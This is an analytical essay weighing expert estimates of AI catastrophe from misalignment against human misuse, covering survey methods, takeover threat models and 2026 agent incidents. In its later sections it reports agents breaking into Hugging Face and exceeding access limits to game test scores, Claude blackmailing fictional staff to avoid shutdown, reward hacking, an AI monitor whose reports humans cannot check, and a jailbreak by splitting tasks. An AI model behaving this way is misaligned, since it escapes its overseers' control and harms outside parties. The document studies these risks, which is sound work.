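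Others have criticised the response rate, because the sample overstates the worry in the field if researchers who worry about AI are more likely to reply. About 40% of respondents to *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* put at least a 10% chance on extinction or something similar. In the online discussion of the survey, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano calculated that the true share would be only about 20% if worried researchers were three times as likely to answer as others. He thought an effect of this size was implausible, because AI Impacts had presented the survey as being about progress in AI.

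The 2023 invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. AI Impacts paid respondents, typically $50, and sent many reminders. About 15% of those who opened the survey left without answering anything. They could see at most three pages, and only the third mentioned extinction. Among those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end.

AI Impacts' best evidence comes from respondents who said they had given little or very little thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines. Their median was also 5%. People with no particular interest in the subject are unlikely to have taken a survey to raise an alarm, so this is strong evidence that committed activists did not produce the result. But it also means that many answers came from people who had hardly considered the question, and a vivid phrase could most easily change their estimates.

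Women responded at about 66% of the average rate and tended to expect less extreme outcomes, good or bad. Researchers who were undergraduates in Asia responded at 84% of the average rate and gave higher medians for extinction or disempowerment, so AI Impacts infers that a sample with more of these researchers would show slightly more concern. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* warns that such surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential.

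A poll at a Harvard event suggests how much self-selection can matter when nothing limits it. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that the audience, before hearing the speakers, gave a mean of 50.5% on an adapted form of the broad question, against 16.2% for the AI researchers. The audience had chosen to attend an event on existential risk, while AI Impacts wrote to authors individually and kept the topic vague. Other differences also contributed, including changed wording, answers in ranges and more than two years of AI progress between the polls.

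AI Impacts emphasizes that its 2023 survey had a 15% response rate, against 4% for the London survey. The London team reports 7.6%, which is the share of the 99,516 people it invited who began the survey, while 4.3% ended up in the analysis. AI Impacts' 15% includes everyone who entered any answer, so the fairer comparison is with the 7.6%. By that measure, AI Impacts' 2023 rate was about twice the London survey's, and by December 2024 its rate had fallen to 10%. AI Impacts also objects that the London team excluded about 20% of completed surveys. It excluded 23% of replies in its own latest round, though it had a clear reason.

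Low response rates are common in surveys of this size. AI Impacts cites an analysis of 199 surveys in which the median rate was 26%, but the expected rate for lists of more than 20,000 people was around 10%.

Critics have also asked whether researchers who answer 5% mean it literally, since the public gave far lower answers when the Forecasting Research Institute asked for odds and included examples of rare events such as death by lightning. AI Impacts replies that someone who believes the chance is one in a million would write 0% or 1%, not 5%. Respondents who have thought a lot about advanced AI also give similar or slightly higher numbers than the others, which would be surprising if reflection led people towards tiny probabilities. Nobody appears to have tried the odds format on machine-learning researchers, so AI Impacts' reply is untested. If the format did lower their answers, it might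 lower them more for some causes than others, which would also change the split between causes.

AI Impacts published the December 2024 answers more than 18 months after collecting them. Asked which pace of AI development would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 34% of researchers chose slower, 34% faster and 29% the current pace. The share in favour of much slower development had risen from 5% to 9% since the previous survey, and 72% wanted more research on AI safety. In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a newer survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. The two surveys may have reached different researchers and offered different options, so the increase in support for slowing may be smaller than it looks.

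## Estimates that put most of the risk on misaligned AI, 2021–2026

AI Impacts' surveys measure how worried thousands of researchers are, but give little information about why. A few people who study AI risk professionally have published a separate probability for misaligned AI, as Ord did with his 1 in 10, and explained their reasoning. They include Joe Carlsmith, Paul Christiano, Ryan Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris, whose estimates range from 5% to 40% but cover different events and deadlines. Of these four, only Christiano and Greenblatt also gave a total for other causes, which is needed to calculate misalignment's share.

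### Carlsmith's six premises

Joe Carlsmith wrote the most explicit of these arguments in April 2021, when he worked at Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from misaligned, power-seeking AI at about 5% by 2070. He argues in six steps:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that beat the best humans at tasks such as science, strategy or persuasion, that make and carry out plans, and that understand what they would gain from power over people.
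2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy these systems.
3. It is much harder to build ones that would never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive enough to deploy.
4. Some of the deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways, and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage.
5. The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
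6. That loss is an existential catastrophe.

Carlsmith gave each step a rough probability, assuming that the earlier steps hold, and multiplied them. The product can be small even if no step is unlikely, since six steps at 61% each give about 5%. In May 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10%. Modest increases at every step can double the result in this way, since six steps at just over 68% each give 10%.

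Carlsmith thought he should perhaps add a percentage point or two to his estimate for power-seeking scenarios that do not strictly fit the six steps. A commenter on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* replied that this still left Carlsmith about 93% to 95% confident that no such disaster would happen in half a century, which seemed far too confident to the commenter.

The forecaster Eli Lifland thought the way the argument divides up the problem pushes estimates down. In *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* he objects that it is built around avoiding a catastrophe, when the aim should be to reach a state where catastrophe is extremely unlikely. Suppose that reaching safety requires six things to go right, each with a 90% chance. All six go right only 53% of the time, which leaves a 47% chance of failure. Someone might find 61% reasonable for each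 of six steps towards disaster and 90% reasonable for each step towards safety, without noticing that the two lists imply a 5% and a 47% chance of catastrophe. The second list isn't neutral either, since it assumes that a single failure is enough to cause a catastrophe.

Carlsmith says there are many other reasons to worry about AI, including other existential risks, but he gives no probabilities for them. His 5% estimate covers only a misaligned takeover, so it doesn't show whether misuse is more or less likely.

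### Christiano's breakdown

In 2023, Paul Christiano, the alignment researcher whose 2019 essay supplied two of the scenarios in the 2020 survey, guessed that the chance of an AI takeover was 22%. *Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model* attributes 15 percentage points of this to AI systems that humans build. The other 7 come from cases where those systems don't take over but build smarter ones, and a takeover follows later.

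He also gave probabilities for two broader outcomes within ten years of "powerful AI", by which he meant AI that makes human labour obsolete. Subtracting the takeover figures gives the risk from everything else:

| Outcome within ten years of powerful AI | From AI takeover | From other causes | Total | Takeover's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most people die | 11% | 9% | 20% | 55% |
| Humanity irreversibly messes up its future | 22% | 24% | 46% | 48% |

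Takeover is the largest cause in Christiano's breakdown, but it accounts for only about half the risk of mass death and about half the risk of a permanently bad future. The 9% for mass death from other causes would include a war or terrorist attack made worse by AI. Another 15 percentage points cover futures that go permanently wrong without a takeover or mass death. One reader was surprised that Christiano thought humanity "going crazy" after it gets advanced AI was about as likely as a takeover.

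Christiano asked readers to treat the numbers as having half a significant figure. He said he might answer the same question with 33%, 50% or 66% on different days, and that only the 15% estimate had much to do with his job. By that standard, the gap between 48% and 55% is too small to be meaningful.

His figures already assume that people will try to prevent a takeover. Without that effort, he would raise the 15% for systems built by humans to about 50%. Someone who agreed with him about the technology but expected less from safety work would therefore put a larger share of the risk on misalignment.

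### Greenblatt and Shlegeris

Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gave his estimates in a conversation with his colleague Shlegeris, *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*, which was recorded in about mid-2025 and released about five months later. Greenblatt put the chance of a misaligned AI takeover at about 35%, with no deadline, and the chance that something goes catastrophically wrong during AI development at about 50%. The extra 15 points include authoritarian takeovers and power grabs by people who would do very bad things with the world.

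Misalignment's conditional share is therefore about 70%, the highest of the four. It could be slightly lower, because Greenblatt excluded from the 50% any takeover by AI that turned out to behave fairly reasonably, but may have counted some of those takeovers in the 35%.

Greenblatt's 70% also depends on what he counts as a catastrophe. He thinks that if people stay in control, and most of the world is about as democratic as France, humanity might still get only 10% or 20% of the value it could have had, mainly because people won't think hard about what to do with it. He doesn't count this as a catastrophe. If he did, as a literal reading of "a permanent loss of most of humanity's potential" would require, misalignment would account for much less than 70% of the risk.

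Shlegeris and Greenblatt both said that their largest source of uncertainty about how good the future will be is what the people in control decide to do with it, rather than AI takeover. Greenblatt still thought that most people should work on preventing takeover, because that risk is easier to reduce. Shlegeris also described a kind of purity test among people who care about the long-term future, in which worrying about who controls AI can look soft compared with worrying about takeover. If he is right, some published estimates may put more of the risk on misalignment for social reasons.

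In an interview released on 11 August 2026 (Dwarkesh Podcast, *Ryan Greenblatt*), Greenblatt put the chance of an AI takeover by 2040 at "around 35 or 40%". That is at least as high as his earlier figure, even though it covers only the period to 2040, so he may have become more worried, but he gave both numbers loosely. In a 2026 online discussion, Shlegeris put the chance of an AI takeover within ten years at about 35%.

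| Person | Date | Event | Deadline | Probability | Misalignment's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith | April 2021 | Existential catastrophe from misaligned, power-seeking AI | 2070 | About 5% | No total given |
| Carlsmith | May 2022 | The same | 2070 | More than 10% | No total given |
| Christiano | 2023 | AI takeover | Nearly all within ten years of powerful AI | 22% | About half |
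| Greenblatt | Mid-2025 | Misaligned AI takeover | None | About 35% | About 70% |
| Shlegeris | 2026 | AI takeover | Ten years | About 35% | No total given |
| Greenblatt | August 2026 | AI takeover | 2040 | 35–40% | No total given |

The estimates rise over time, but four people are too few to establish a trend, especially since the later estimates come from two colleagues. Christiano and the Redwood researchers also belong to a small field whose members read one another's work closely, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had reached their estimates independently.

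### How many people would die?

In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (Redwood Research, autumn 2025), Greenblatt estimates that a takeover by misaligned AI would kill, on average, about half of the people alive at the time, with about a 25% chance of extinction.

The largest risk Greenblatt identifies is industrial growth. AI systems that expanded industry as fast as possible might boil the oceans or strip the planet for materials, killing people as a side effect. But an AI that kept people alive would probably delay its expansion by less than a month and lose well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach, so even a very slight preference for human survival could be enough. Greenblatt thinks there is about an 85% chance that the AI would have one, either because it cares a little or because someone else, such as an alien civilisation, would reward it for sparing people.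 He gives a 15% to 20% chance that this preference would not be enough, for instance because competing AI systems could not risk any delay. Overall, he estimates about a 25% chance that industrial growth kills a large fraction of people, including a 15% chance that it kills everyone.

An AI might also want to kill people, or to change them so much that it amounted to killing them. Greenblatt considers this unlikely and adds about 4 points of extinction risk for it. Third, killing most people might make the takeover easier, which adds about 5 points. The three sum to 24%. In the remaining cases he expects about 35% of people to die, which adds about 26 points and brings the expected deaths to half of humanity.

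Combined with Greenblatt's estimate of a 35% to 40% chance of takeover by 2040, this gives a 9% to 10% chance that a takeover by then leads to extinction, although the extinction could come up to 300 years later. Shlegeris said that he mostly agreed with the notes, which would put his figure at about 9%. Christiano similarly expected most people to die in half of takeovers.

The 85% is the weakest figure. A commenter on the notes put the chance that such an AI would care about people even a little at no more than 10% to 15%, arguing that a system that had learned to value humans for their own sake would probably not have taken over. Using the commenter's figure would make extinction the most likely result of a takeover. Greenblatt doubts that disagreements of this size should change what anyone does, because people would lose control of their future in either case.

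### Reasons for putting misalignment first

Much of the argument that misalignment is the larger danger comes from comparing an AI system that has its own aims with a malicious person who has an obedient AI system.

Carlsmith argues that a highly capable system with the wrong aims would keep working towards them and would have a reason to gain power, because power helps with almost any goal. He contrasts this with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread. Such a system could also run as a very large number of copies. Greenblatt also expects AI's abilities to grow fast, and thinks that once AI matches the best human AI researchers, it could make four or five years' worth of progress in one year.

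In the Dwarkesh Podcast interview, he described one way this could end in a takeover. Developers train AI systems by rewarding success on tasks, and the systems learn to pursue whatever earns a good score, including by cheating. Developers catch some of the cheating and train against it, but reward the cheating they miss. Companies then give large teams of these systems difficult work, such as designing the next generation of AI. At some point, deceiving the company and seizing control of it becomes easier than doing the work. The systems might also give the next generation aims that suit them, in which case only the few systems working on that project would need to cooperate.

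The interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, asked why such a system wouldn't just hack into OpenAI, give itself full marks and stop. Greenblatt replied that OpenAI would secure its servers and train its systems not to attack them, and that the systems left after this might plan further ahead or have broader aims. Patel also doubted that billions of copies, including those of rival companies, would join a conspiracy merely because developers had trained them to work in teams. Greenblatt pointed out that AI systems inherit traits from earlier models in ways their makers don't see. He said Google DeepMind had found that its models often sounded depressed, and that the trait persisted after researchers removed every visibly depressed example from one set of training data. That shows a mood can pass unnoticed from one model to the next, but it doesn't show that a coordinated plan could. I think Patel's second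 doubt is the strongest reply to this part of the argument.

A misaligned system could also resist correction, whereas a criminal's tools usually don't resist the police. Bengio and colleagues report that AI models now more often tell tests apart from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a test may miss a dangerous ability. The best counterargument is that weaker systems will fail in visible ways first, and people will fix them or stop. Patel expected that an AI that killed a thousand people to raise a company's profits would shock society into acting. Greenblatt agreed that this was plausible, and thought that fairly ordinary measures might be enough if companies took them. He worried that they wouldn't, because the United States and China would be racing each other and because a quick fix could make incidents rarer without removing their cause. Christiano's estimates of 15%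 with prevention and 50% without it suggest how much depends on the response.

Another argument is that hardly anyone wants to kill everybody, so few people would use AI to do it. Ord's estimate for engineered pandemics relies on similar reasoning. But Greenblatt's notes suggest that few AI systems would want to kill everybody either, as he assigns only 4 of his 25 points of extinction risk to that motive. Extinction is still less likely under a dictator than under a misaligned AI, because most human rulers need other people and care about some of them, while an AI with full control might do neither. Rulers' need and concern for other people give much less protection against a lasting dictatorship, or against a war that kills billions without anyone intending it.

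Finally, people who misuse AI will face defenders who have AI too. In the 2022 tournament, some forecasters expected AI to speed up vaccines and antidotes. With misalignment, though, the defenders' own systems may be misaligned. Greenblatt imagines an AI whose job is to report conspiracies among other AIs. It reports one, but the humans who investigate find nothing because the scheme is too complicated for them to follow.

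Two replies weaken this contrast. Attackers choose when to strike and can succeed before a vaccine exists, so equally good AI does not put attackers and defenders on equal terms. Defenders also have some protection against misaligned systems. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* that sufficient safety measures might keep even an unaligned system under control. They cite Shlegeris and Greenblatt, who are among the people most worried about takeover and have worked on a way to prevent it without solving alignment.

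### How far experts disagree

Expert estimates of AI risk differ enormously. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy at 99.99%, while Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, thinks an AI catastrophe is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer, gives 10% to 20%, but told CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities "is really just making a wild guess". Most of these estimates are for AI catastrophe in general, so they show how much experts disagree about the total risk but not about its causes.

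Experts agree more about present systems. According to Axios, the *International AI Safety Report* concluded in February 2026 that these systems could not cause humanity to lose control. Bengio and colleagues class loss of control as a malfunction, separate from malicious use, a split that matches the one between misalignment and misuse fairly well.

Uuk and colleagues assessed the evidence for loss of control by reviewing 19 recent experimental studies of eight AI properties that could lead to it, such as deception, self-preservation and self-replication. Three of them rated each study on whether it measured what it claimed to, whether it covered the whole property, and whether its results would hold outside the laboratory. They judged loss of control "weakly plausible", which is a rating of the evidence and not a probability.

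The evidence was broadest for strategic deception, with seven assessments. On self-copying, one study found some support and another found evidence against it. For situational awareness, a system's knowledge of what it is and what situation it is in, the evidence from the best study pointed against it. None of the 19 scored highly on whether its results would hold in real use. The team chose studies partly for their influence, and striking results attract more attention, so the review probably overstates the case for danger in that respect. It may also understate the case because it covers only systems released up to mid-2025.

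### The agent incidents of 2026

Between July and September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed several cases in which their AI agents, without being asked, had broken into other organisations' computers or bypassed limits on their own access. In the best-known case, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test in July broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. METR, which investigated, reported in August that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored. Hundreds of agents had taken part and exchanged messages, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart.

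These cases fit misalignment better than misuse, since the agents pursued something their developers had not intended. They also supply part of what Uuk and colleagues found missing, since the agents attacked real companies, though they were still taking tests. The incidents showed that agents will work together and break rules to get a good score, which is how Greenblatt's takeover story starts. They did not show agents seeking lasting power, and people found out and intervened. Greenblatt could not discuss the Hugging Face case in the interview because he was helping to lead an investigation into it.

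These incidents are also evidence about misuse. An agent that can break into a well-defended company to improve its test score could presumably do the same for a criminal if its developer's safeguards failed. Forecasters who raised their estimates of misalignment risk after July would have some reason to raise their estimates of misuse risk too.

### Did anyone change their estimate?

The blogger Liam Robins raised his probability of AI doom from 3.38% in mid-2025 to 17.42% in *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*, published on 6 August 2026. He mentioned the incidents but attributed most of the rise to a change of method.

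Robins starts from his own estimate, based on a chain of claims about AI, and then adjusts it for what others believe. His own estimate rose only from 37.5% to 42.22%. In 2025 he had cut it to less than a tenth, partly because the developers and governments with the best information did not seem alarmed. He now thinks that was a mistake. He still gives 60% of the weight to superforecasters, whose median is 0.88% for an AI catastrophe by 2050, and 40% to himself:

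0.88 + 0.4 × (42.22 − 0.88) = 17.42

Applying the new method to his old estimate of 37.5% would have given about 15.5%. The change of method therefore accounts for about 12 of the 14 points, and what he learned in a year accounts for about 2.

The incidents moved Robins's estimates on those 2 points in opposite directions. Agents had hacked outside databases and sent one another secret messages. Robins cited this as weak evidence against the hope that more intelligent systems will also be more moral, and he cut his probability for it from 30% to 15%. But he raised the chance that people would catch a misaligned AI in time from 20% to 30%, because the incidents had come early and companies and officials were responding. The superforecaster figure he relied on came from a survey in May and June, before the July attack, so it can't show whether they changed their minds afterward.

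Patel ended the August interview more inclined to believe that AI systems would keep cheating and that this could become very destructive, but he still did not think a takeover very likely, and he gave no number. In September, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, said he put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). He was backing a colleague, Jacob Coxon, who had resigned and accused leading AI companies of gambling with people's lives. Hubinger's figure is close to the 9% to 10% implied by Greenblatt's estimates, but in the reported comment he did not divide the risk by cause or say whether his number had changed since the summer.

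## Estimates that put as much or more of the risk on human misuse, 2023–2026

Researchers who think takeover is unlikely, or who worry at least as much about what people will do with AI, have given fewer figures for comparing the two risks than Christiano and Greenblatt did. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope gave a figure for takeover but none for misuse. Dario Amodei gave a single figure for both risks combined. Geoffrey Hinton ranked the two kinds of risk, but his percentage applies to only one of them.

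### What each figure covers

In late 2023, Belrose, then at the non-profit research group EleutherAI, and Pope, a doctoral student at Oregon State University, published the essay "AI is easy to control". They put the chance of a catastrophic AI takeover at about 1%, and thought this risk deserved some attention but was not the world's main danger. Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, describes the 1% as the risk of extinction in one place and the risk of takeover in another. The difference matters because, on Greenblatt's estimates, only about a quarter of takeovers would lead to extinction.

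The 1% estimate covers only takeover, and it is low enough that the risk from misuse could easily exceed it. Ord put the risk from engineered pandemics at 1 in 30 over a century. Someone who accepted both estimates and attributed about 30% of the pandemic risk to AI misuse would consider misuse as large a risk as takeover, even before counting wars or dictatorships.

In a June 2025 interview on the podcast *The Diary of a CEO*, Hinton said that people misusing AI accounted for most of the risks and all of the short-term ones. He said the other kind of risk came from AI becoming so intelligent that it decides it doesn't need us, and his well-known 10% to 20% estimate is for this second kind. The misuse dangers he listed included cyberattacks, engineered viruses and corrupted elections, few of which could end humanity's prospects, so "most of the risks" doesn't give misuse's share of catastrophic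 risk. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* similarly puts surveillance, disinformation and military misuse ahead of a rogue superintelligence, on the grounds that they are more pressing, and gives no probabilities.

Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, estimated in a 2023 podcast interview that there was a 10% to 25% chance of something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilisation. He included the AI model itself going wrong, its misuse by people, organisations or countries, and conflict that it provokes between them, so the figure does not show how he divides the risk between misuse and misalignment.

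In *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay, Dario Amodei separates the risks of AI by asking readers to imagine a new country appearing around 2027, with 50 million people all more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, and to assess it as a national security adviser would. The country might have hostile aims of its own, which he calls autonomy risk. If it merely follows instructions, terrorists might hire some of its people to cause destruction, or a dictator or company might use all of them to seize power. He also worries about economic disruption and the indirect effects of very fast progress.

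Amodei says we should probably worry substantially more about powerful actors seizing power than about small groups causing destruction. Some later forecasters treat such power seizures as a category of their own. He doesn't rank either risk against autonomy risk, and writes that nothing in the essay is intended "to communicate certainty or even likelihood". He rejects the argument that misalignment can be shown from first principles to be inevitable, or even probable, but calls it a real risk. He also has a commercial interest in the subject. One of his main proposals, denying advanced chips to China, would hold back some of Anthropic's competitors, although he counts AI companies among the actors that might abuse their power.

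### Does current training produce obedient systems?

The argument for putting more of the risk on misuse starts with the claim that current training mostly produces AI that does what people ask. Belrose and Pope argued that developers have far more control over an AI system than anyone has over a person, because they can read and change every number inside it, decide everything it sees, and reset its memory to repeat an experiment exactly. They wrote that if a system were secretly planning to kill people, training would tend to dismantle the plan, because the circuitry behind it could be used for the task instead. Most children grow up reasonably decent even though parents and teachers have much cruder tools.

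Byrnes doubts the comparison with children. He thinks most of the credit belongs to evolved inborn drives, and nobody knows exactly what those drives are. He also points out that people can hold a secret desire for years without their brains erasing it. Developers may be able to read every number in a language model, but explaining why it produced one word rather than another could take decades.

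Byrnes objects more broadly that the essay assumes future AI will be trained like the language models of 2023. A system that kept learning as it worked, as people do, would have changed by the time its developers finished testing it. He conceded that if AI did stay like those models, many of the optimistic arguments seemed plausible to him, though so did many pessimistic ones. Training has since changed slightly from what the essay described. Developers now rely more on rewarding success at tasks, as Ord noted in 2025, though their systems are still language models.

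Experiments have also weakened the claim that AI models do what they are told. Amodei reports that Anthropic's model Claude sometimes blackmailed fictional employees who were about to shut it down, and that other companies' models often did the same. In another experiment, developers told Claude not to cheat but trained it on tasks where it could. It cheated, then behaved destructively in other ways, as if it had concluded that it was a bad person. The developers solved this problem by telling Claude that cheating was allowed.

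Critics call such experiments artificial. Amodei answers that ordinary training may contain similar traps that nobody notices until afterwards, and that the cheating experiment used real training tasks. Researchers also did not stage the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. But the fix for the cheating gives Belrose and Pope some support, since developers found the cause and removed it by changing the wording.

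"Mostly obedient" still seems a fair description of the AI that people use every day, but that obedience is better evidence about the risk of misuse than about the risk of takeover. A terrorist needs only a system that helps its user, as these systems ordinarily do, while a takeover could come from a rare failure in a very capable system. Amodei adds that companies use similar training methods, so the same failure could appear in many systems at once.

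A disobedient AI would also have to be good at taking over to succeed. *The bullseye framework: my case against AI doom* argues that a general AI would have flaws, especially at tasks nobody built it for, such as conquering the planet. A reader replied that developers may well train AI in strategic planning, cybersecurity and running large organisations, which are most of the skills a conqueror needs. I think the reply is strong, and that the same training would make AI more useful to a human conqueror.

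Belrose and Pope also rejected the argument that jailbreaks, prompts that get round a model's safeguards, show that AI is hard to control. They saw a jailbreak as a way of controlling the AI. *Some quick thoughts on "AI is easy to control"* agrees that people who fear extinction don't rely on jailbreaks to make their case, but argues that techniques for shaping weaker systems won't keep control of smarter ones. In the discussion of Byrnes's post, Sam Marks also questioned whether the essay's arguments extend to systems much smarter than people. That question matters less for misuse, because a jailbreak gives a malicious user control of the system and takes it from the developer.

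### More capability in more hands

An AI that does what people ask will also do what malicious people ask. Like Ord, Amodei thinks that the people able to cause a catastrophe rarely want to, since someone who could release a plague probably has a doctorate in molecular biology, a stable personality and a career to lose. He names exceptions, such as the mathematician Theodore Kaczynski, who mailed bombs for years, and the cult Aum Shinrikyo, which killed 14 people with nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995. None of them had a contagious weapon. An AI that guided an average person through making one, over weeks or months, would give the ability to people who already have the motive.

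The evidence that AI makes biological attacks easier is mixed but has grown stronger. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung cite an early study suggesting that language models could make dangerous pathogens easier to obtain, and two later ones in which people planning a simulated biological attack did no better with a model than with the internet alone. By mid-2025, according to Amodei, Anthropic's measurements suggested that its models might be doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in several relevant areas. Anthropic was measuring its own products, and the measurements cover parts of the process, not a finished weapon.

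People who consider misalignment the larger risk can reply that developers can withhold this help. Anthropic runs a separate program that detects and blocks answers about biological weapons, at close to 5% of the cost of running some of its models. But Amodei says not every company has such a filter, and competition may tempt companies to drop theirs. Anyone can also remove the safeguards from a model whose weights are public. Other barriers are weak too. Amodei cites a study in which 36 of 38 companies that sell custom DNA filled an order containing the sequence of the 1918 flu.

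Misuse requires a willing person but no new failure inside the AI. Amodei thinks the best objection to worrying about misuse is that there may be too few such people. Biological weapons can infect the attacker, are hard to aim, and lack the appeal of military-style violence, and most disturbed people would lack the patience for months of work. He considers this weak protection because some terrorists do plan for years and the motive "only has to materialize once".

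That argument depends heavily on how likely each capable person is to carry out an attack, which nobody knows. If a million people could carry out a mass-casualty attack with AI's help, and each had a 1 in 10 million chance of doing so in any year, the chance of at least one attack within ten years would be about 63%. If each had a 1 in a billion chance, it would be about 1%. Attempts so far are a poor guide to the rate because AI has only recently become useful for this. Published forecasts of AI-enabled epidemics are a better source than the argument alone.

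Amodei speaks of an attack with casualties "potentially in the millions or more", which would be a historic disaster but not an existential catastrophe. His main exception is mirror life, organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary cells. Possibly nothing on Earth could digest them, so in the worst case they could crowd out all other life. Scientists warned in 2024 that people could plausibly create mirror bacteria within one to a few decades, and Amodei fears that AI far more capable than today's could shorten that time. Someone who considers mirror life a serious threat could attribute a large share of extinction risk to misuse.

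Byrnes disputes the idea that misuse takes a willing person while takeover takes a technical failure. He writes that he would expect an AI takeover even if controlling AI were technically easy, because some people would choose not to control it. They might want a system that pursues profit or victory relentlessly, think it wrong to build an AI with no aims of its own, believe that disaster is impossible, welcome AI as humanity's successor, or just be curious. He thinks nobody who weighed all this carefully could put the chance of a takeover as low as 1%. In his view, either danger needs only one person, malicious for misuse or careless for takeover, and careless people probably outnumber malicious ones.

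### Does misuse come first?

Hinton's remark about short-term risks suggests another reason to emphasise misuse. Criminals can use the AI that exists now, while a takeover needs far more capable systems, so the split depends on the period considered. As a hypothetical example, misuse might carry a 0.2% chance of catastrophe every year from 2026, while takeover carries none until 2031 and then adds 9 percentage points over the next ten years. Misuse would then account for all the risk up to 2031 but only 25% of the risk up to 2041 (3 of 12 percentage points). A person could therefore rank misuse first for this decade and misalignment first for the century without contradiction.

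Early dangers also give people a chance to learn from smaller disasters. Amodei expects misalignment to offer less of that chance, because an AI more capable than people has many more ways to act, including hiding what it does, so some faults might appear only when it is too late to fix them. Those who think takeover could happen within a few years also reply that the period when misuse is the only serious danger may be very short. Greenblatt's estimate of a 35% to 40% chance of takeover by 2040 leaves little time for such a period.

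### A large-scale case: AI-led espionage

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that hackers had used Claude in an espionage campaign against about 30 organisations around the world and had broken into a small number of them. Anthropic judged that a Chinese state-sponsored group was responsible, and estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the work while people stepped in at a few important decisions. The hackers got past Claude's safeguards by dividing the operation into harmless-looking tasks and pretending to work for a security company testing its clients' defences.

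The case supports several parts of the argument for putting much of the risk on misuse. The AI did roughly what its users asked, the attackers were willing to use it to cause harm, and the developer's safeguards failed for a time. It doesn't show that AI can make an unskilled person dangerous, since a state-sponsored group already has skilled hackers. Claude also sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work, which made the attack less effective. Anthropic noticed the campaign and shut it down, although the public account comes from Anthropic itself.

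This case is much weaker evidence about catastrophe, since the attackers wanted information and nobody is known to have died. Amodei ranks cyberattacks well below biological attacks because they are much less likely to kill people and because defenders have a better chance of keeping up with them than with a pathogen, which spreads by itself while vaccines and treatment have to reach huge numbers of people. After this case, a forecaster could reasonably raise their estimate of damaging AI-led cyberattacks a great deal and their estimate of extinction from misuse hardly at all.

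### How making AI obedient can raise the risk

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung explain how methods that reduce misalignment could increase misuse. In one common method, people compare a model's answers, and training pushes the model towards the ones they prefer. This makes it more helpful and honest, and therefore much more useful to someone with dangerous aims than a model without that training. Developers also train it to refuse harmful requests, but a small amount of further training can undo that.

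Another method, representation engineering, changes a model's internal activity directly. It can make a model more honest or less inclined to seek power, but it can also do the opposite. Researchers at Anthropic acknowledged that constitutional AI, in which an AI grades answers against written principles, has a similar problem, since it also makes harmful systems easier to train.

How much each method adds to the risk depends on who can use it. Anyone who can send a model a message can try to jailbreak it. Retraining a model requires access to a service that allows it, and representation engineering requires access to the model's internals. Users of a closed model don't have access to its internals, but its designers do, as does anyone who steals a model's weights or downloads public ones. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung therefore worry about designers at least as much as users, and about governments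 or companies that might coerce designers.

Some safety goals can also make misuse easier. Many researchers want AI to be corrigible, meaning that people can change its aims if they turn out to be wrong, but whoever controls a corrigible system can also give it bad aims. If an AI's aims matched its operators' only once, they would stop matching as the operators changed their minds, so the AI would be a poor tool for a long plan to seize power. An AI that kept following its operators would be less likely to take over but much more useful to a dictator.

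The tradeoff isn't logically necessary. An AI that served everyone's interests would have no outsiders to harm, although somebody might retrain it. A very capable AI might also resist misuse on its own, but customers may not want an assistant that refuses orders. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung see more promise in robustness research, which tries to keep a system's behaviour stable under hostile or unfamiliar inputs, and in methods that limit the damage an AI can do even if it has the wrong aims. Slower competition, independent risk assessments and clearer legal liability would probably reduce both risks.

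They examined only a few techniques in a young field, call the matter "necessarily speculative", and don't conclude that people should give up on alignment. Partial alignment could give people enough control to prevent an AI takeover but not enough to carry out a catastrophic plan. It could also do little to prevent a takeover while still letting people misuse the system.

Policies that reduce one danger can also increase another. Amodei writes that taking time to build AI safely conflicts with democracies' need to stay ahead of authoritarian states, and that overreacting to AI-assisted terrorism could lead to a surveillance state.

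### When the split depends on alignment succeeding

Amodei's discussion of terrorism begins by supposing that the problem of autonomy has been solved. Others who fear the human use of powerful AI make a similar assumption. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes experts who expect the first country or company to build superintelligence to dominate all others. These experts assume that its operators will be able to control it, while those who expect extinction think they won't.

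Much of the disagreement over the split may therefore come down to how likely alignment is to succeed. Suppose four forecasters agree that there is a 20% chance of an AI-caused catastrophe if alignment fails and a 5% chance of a human-caused one if it succeeds. They differ only about whether it will succeed:

| Chance that alignment succeeds | Risk from misalignment | Risk from misuse | Total | Misuse's share |
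|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18% | 0.5% | 18.5% | 3% |
| 50% | 10% | 2.5% | 12.5% | 20% |
| 80% | 4% | 4% | 8% | 50% |
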